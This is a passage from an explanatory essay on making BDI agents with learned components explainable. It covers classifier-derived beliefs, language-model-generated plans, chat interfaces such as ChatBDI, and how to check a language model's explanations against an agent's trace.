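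At time 15 the score is 0.62, and the rover stops. The trace accurately records the belief, the plan and the stop. It would contain the same entries if the score had been 0.51 or 0.99, or if the classifier had misclassified a shadow as a hole.

A second explanation, of the classifier, has to start from the image, the score, the cut-off and the version of the classifier, all of which the software can store. It also has to identify what in the image made the difference. A developer can look for this by covering parts of the picture and running the classifier again. With invented numbers, the results might be:

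| Change to the image | Score | Belief that the terrain is unsafe | Rover's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | Yes | Stops |
| Cover the rock | 0.55 | Yes | Stops |
| Cover the shadow | 0.31 | No | Drives on |

The rock raised the score, but the agent would have stopped without it. An explanation of the classifier alone might include both the rock and the shadow. To find out that only the shadow mattered, the developer has to rerun the agent's plan selection with each new score.

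To link the explanation of the agent's action to the explanation of the classifier's output, the software can store with each belief the ID of the classifier run that produced it. The explainer also has to translate the foil, which is the alternative the user asks about. If a user asks a rover "Why did you stop rather than drive on?", the explainer traces the stop to the belief that the terrain was unsafe, then explains why the classifier's output was "unsafe" rather than "safe". The combined answer is that the rover stopped because it believed the terrain was unsafe, and it believed this because of a dark area on the left of the image.

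The half of this answer about the classifier is less reliable than the other half. A picture with a covered patch may look unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the covering itself could change the score. The experiment also doesn't show why the classifier treats shadows as dangerous. Most of the holes in its training pictures may have been in shadow, but a developer could find that out only by examining those pictures.

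Agiollo and Omicini warn that turning a network's output into a belief is difficult because networks can be overconfident. They suggest using logics that attach probabilities to beliefs or tolerate contradictions. If the rover stored the classifier's score with the belief, it could have a plan to take another picture whenever the score was close to the cut-off. The explanation could then mention the uncertainty, although an overconfident classifier's scores would often not show it.

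### An architecture for hazardous environments

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) presents the design of a system that keeps the evidence for such a joint explanation. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next, and a separate component, the Explainer, answers the operator's questions. Together they form the Central Executive. Learned parts do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

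All of the system's information has to reach the Central Executive. Other components may communicate directly with each other only if the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. The Explainer stores raw sensor data with the beliefs that came from it, and records which plan each event triggered and why.

Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. It sets off for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the rover can cite the obstacle and the rule against collisions, and show the image. If the operator sees only a shadow in the image, they know the rover's belief was wrong without having to understand the classifier.

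The design also lets inspectors ask about actions the rover has not tried. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction in a "dry run" and reports what blocks the plan, for instance that X is too close to a storage drum. Most BDI languages would need changes to allow dry runs.

Luckcuck and colleagues also require developers of such systems to design explanations in from the start, and to ask representative samples of everyone who will rely on the explanations, including operators and regulators, what should be explained. The amount of detail should suit the situation, because a long answer in an emergency could delay the operator's decision.

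The architecture's designers recommend a BDI agent partly because a program called a model checker can examine every possible run of the agent's code. But both the model checker and the dry run test what the agent would choose given its beliefs. One sample property is that the agent will eventually *believe* it has reached its goal, and it might believe this without being there. If the rover's map had a drum in the wrong place, the rover could pass the inspector's test and still drive too close to the real drum. The designers left building the proposed architecture to future work.

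### Learned plan selection

A learned selector replaces the rule that picks one of several applicable plans. Agiollo and Omicini describe early systems that used decision trees to estimate how likely each plan was to succeed. Later systems estimate the reward each plan will bring.

If Jo's program worked this way, the trace could record that the shop and kitchen plans were both applicable, with estimated chances of success of 0.9 and 0.6, which is more informative than a plan's position in a file. With a decision tree, the explainer could also report the path through the tree that led to an estimate, which might show that borrowing a card had failed on four of the last five afternoons. A neural network gives only the number, and explaining it raises the same problems as explaining the terrain classifier.

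Some selectors continue to learn while the agent runs. In the survey, 25 of the 98 systems update their learned parts during use. A developer who replays an earlier decision with an updated selector may get a different choice, so the trace has to identify the version that made the decision.

A learned model can also determine which plans are applicable. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs and context conditions are ordinary sentences. NatBDI uses a language model to test whether the beliefs imply the condition, for example whether "the fridge shelf is bare" implies "there is no beer in the fridge". People can read such beliefs easily, but a developer has to run the model to find out whether a condition holds, which in Jason they can work out by hand.

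### Plans written by a language model

A language model can also write the plans. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, describe an agent that asks a language model for a plan when it has none for a goal. The prompt contains the goal, the agent's beliefs, its available actions and the programmer's descriptions of what these mean. Ordinary code turns the reply into AgentSpeak plans and adds them to the agent's library. The new plans may include new goals and beliefs, but may use only actions the agent already has.

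The test used an agent that has to find its home on a grid with obstacles. Four language models, released between December 2024 and April 2025, each wrote plans for five runs.

| Model | Runs in which the agent got home | Invented goals per run | Invented beliefs per run | Misused goals or beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
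| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Five runs are too few to rank the models, and newer models would probably do better. The last column matters more for explanation. It counts how often a plan used one of the agent's existing goals or beliefs in a way that did not fit the programmer's description. GPT-4.1 did this once per run on average, yet its agent always got home. So a plan can work even when its terms don't mean what they appear to mean, and an explanation that translates those terms into English will be misleading.

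Invented names carry a similar risk. Ciatto and colleagues illustrate their method with a plan that needs a random free direction, for which the model invents a goal and then writes this plan:

`+?random_free_dir(Dir) : free(Dir) & Dir ≠ here`

The plan accepts any free direction except staying put, and nothing in it is random. If the interpreter always took the first match, the agent would go north whenever "north is free" came first among its beliefs, and the explanation "I picked a direction at random" would be false. McDermott's complaint about names in code also applies to this plan, which a language model wrote.

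Winikoff and colleagues, who developed the AgentSpeaX explainer for Jason, worry that generated plans weaken traceability because they lack a stable symbolic structure. This is a fair criticism of systems that leave the plan as unstructured text, as most of those Agiollo and Omicini found do. It applies less to Ciatto and colleagues' agent. Once a plan is in the library, the interpreter checks its conditions like those of any other plan, and a developer can read it before the agent uses it again.

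The trace then shows that the agent stepped north because of the plan and the belief that north was free, but not why the plan was written that way, just as it could not show why the domestic robot's programmer chose five beers. The software should at least store the prompt and the reply, so that a developer can see what information the model had.

### Language models that answer users' questions

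When a language model only puts answers into words, the decision is still fully recorded, but the answer may not match the record. *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents ChatBDI, which adds a chat window to existing Jason programs, including the domestic robot. A language model translates the user's sentence into the agents' message format and translates the reply back into English.

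If the owner asks how the robot handles the goal `has(owner,beer)`, ChatBDI fetches the matching plans and has the model describe them. The owner learns what the robot does when there is beer in the fridge and when there isn't. But the answer comes from the program, not from a trace, so the owner can't tell from it which case applied when the robot ordered five beers.

Gatti and colleagues measured how well language models translate in the other direction, from English into messages. On average, the models got the type of message right 64% of the time, the exact content 25% of the time, and both 17.5% of the time. The best models scored over 90% for the type and 45% for the content. Some of the errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks.

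Other errors could do harm. In the test, the model classified a question beginning with "tell" as a statement. A Jason agent adds statements it receives to its beliefs, so an owner who typed "tell me if there is beer in the fridge" might give the robot the belief that there is beer and change what it does next. ChatBDI replies "not understood" when nothing in the agent's vocabulary is close enough to the user's sentence, but this sentence would probably be accepted because the robot has beliefs about beer.

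Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, measured whether a language model can find the reasons in a log. They used behaviour trees, a common way of programming robots. Like a goal-plan tree, a behaviour tree has sequences and options that the robot tries in order. They simulated a robot running a memory exercise with a typical user, then changed one thing about the user, such as setting memory to zero, and repeated the simulation. They asked why the robot behaved differently at the first point where the two runs diverged. A correct answer had to include what they had changed.

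The paper's own method changes variables in a causal model of the tree, one at a time or together, and recomputes the result. It found the cause every time. The language models received the same information, including the log and a description of the tree, along with examples of correct explanations.

| Language model | Reasons requested | Found the cause | Answers that cited a variable that does not exist |
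|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | One | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| Phi-4 | Several | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | One | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Several | 53% | 31 of 179 |

Some of the invented variables were misnamed versions of real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", did not match anything in the program. Even when a model cited a relevant variable, it often gave the wrong value.

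The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage, because the causal method returned about ten explanations per question on average and got full credit if any of them contained the change. A language model that had to give one reason could choose a valid one that did not contain the change. But only 59% of the reasons DeepSeek gave when limited to one were on the causal method's list. Both models were small enough to run on one computer, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models. They do show that access to a complete log does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

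### Checking an answer against the trace

The simplest safeguard is to leave the language model out. Wang and colleagues use fixed rules in Jason to select the relevant intention and context conditions for their kitchen robot's explanations. Templates can then turn these into sentences. The sentences may read stiffly, but Love and colleagues cite a study in which people found a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree less understandable and less trustworthy than templates.

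If a language model writes the answer, ordinary code can check each factor the answer cites. Suppose the rover's trace contains a battery level of 80% and the belief, at time 15, that the terrain is unsafe. The table gives four faulty answers to "why did you stop?"

| Answer | What is wrong | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| "The slope sensor reported 30 degrees." | No such entry exists | Look the factor up in the trace |
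| "The terrain became unsafe at time 12." | The entry has a different time | Compare times and values |
| "My battery was at 80%." | True, but it made no difference | Change the battery level and run the selection again |
| "The terrain was unsafe because of loose sand." | The trace does not mention sand | Match every part of the sentence to an entry |

Looking factors up in the trace would have caught the invented variables in Love and colleagues' test, but not the remark about the battery, which does appear there. An ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, would not catch the remark either, because it is consistent with everything else the rover believes. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology to keep a robot's explanations logically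 consistent and a language model to make them fluent. When Zuppiroli and colleagues gave a language model an ontology of beliefs, desires and intentions, the ontology sometimes helped the model point out contradictions.

Computing the reasons before passing them to the language model is safer. AgentSpeaX derives each factor from the trace by a fixed rule and gives it a time. For example, it cites an action's pre-condition only if the agent believed it when acting. The language model then only has to put the factors into words, and the software can check that the text contains every factor and nothing else. A person may still have to judge whether the wording is right. In tests on tool logs, Vineis and colleagues had people compare explanations with both the structured report and the original log, because an explanation can match a report that is wrong.

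### How much of the decision the learned parts make

A programmed layer lets a developer fully verify some of an agent's behavior, such as that the rover stops when it believes the terrain is unsafe, whatever the classifier does. The layer can also hold information that a language model might lose, because an intention stored as data stays there until the program removes it. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, point out that language models contradict themselves and forget commitments during long tasks, and are building a BDI architecture around one to prevent this.

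Against this, one can object that the programmed layer may be trivial. "If the terrain is unsafe, stop" is an easy rule, and nearly all the difficulty lies in recognising unsafe terrain. In an extreme case, an agent could have a single plan:

`+!task(T) : true <- .ask_model(T,Action); .perform(Action).`

For any task, this agent gets an action from a language model and performs it. It has goals, a plan and a trace, and its explanations are faithful, but they show only that the model chose the action. AgentSpeaX might omit even that, because it ignores internal actions unless someone has described their conditions and effects to it, and the call to the model could be an internal action without such a description.

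A developer can estimate where a real agent lies between these extremes by replaying its decisions with the learned part's output changed. If reversing the classifier's output changes the rover's action in 90 of 100 recorded decisions, most of the rover's actions depend on the classifier, and an explanation that stops at the belief omits much of why the rover acted. In the other ten, the programmed plans led to the same action either way, perhaps because the rover had already arrived.

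The objection is weaker when the programmed layer can overrule the learned part. Agiollo and Omicini describe a Jason agent that receives suggestions from a decision tree as beliefs, then decides whether to follow them or use rules written by experts. Similarly, the waste-store rover could let a language model propose routes but reject any that pass too close to a drum. The trace would show why the rover rejected a route, but not why the model proposed the route the rover took. The rejection would also depend on where the rover believed the drums were, and if those beliefs came from a classifier, the operator would still need to see the image it used.
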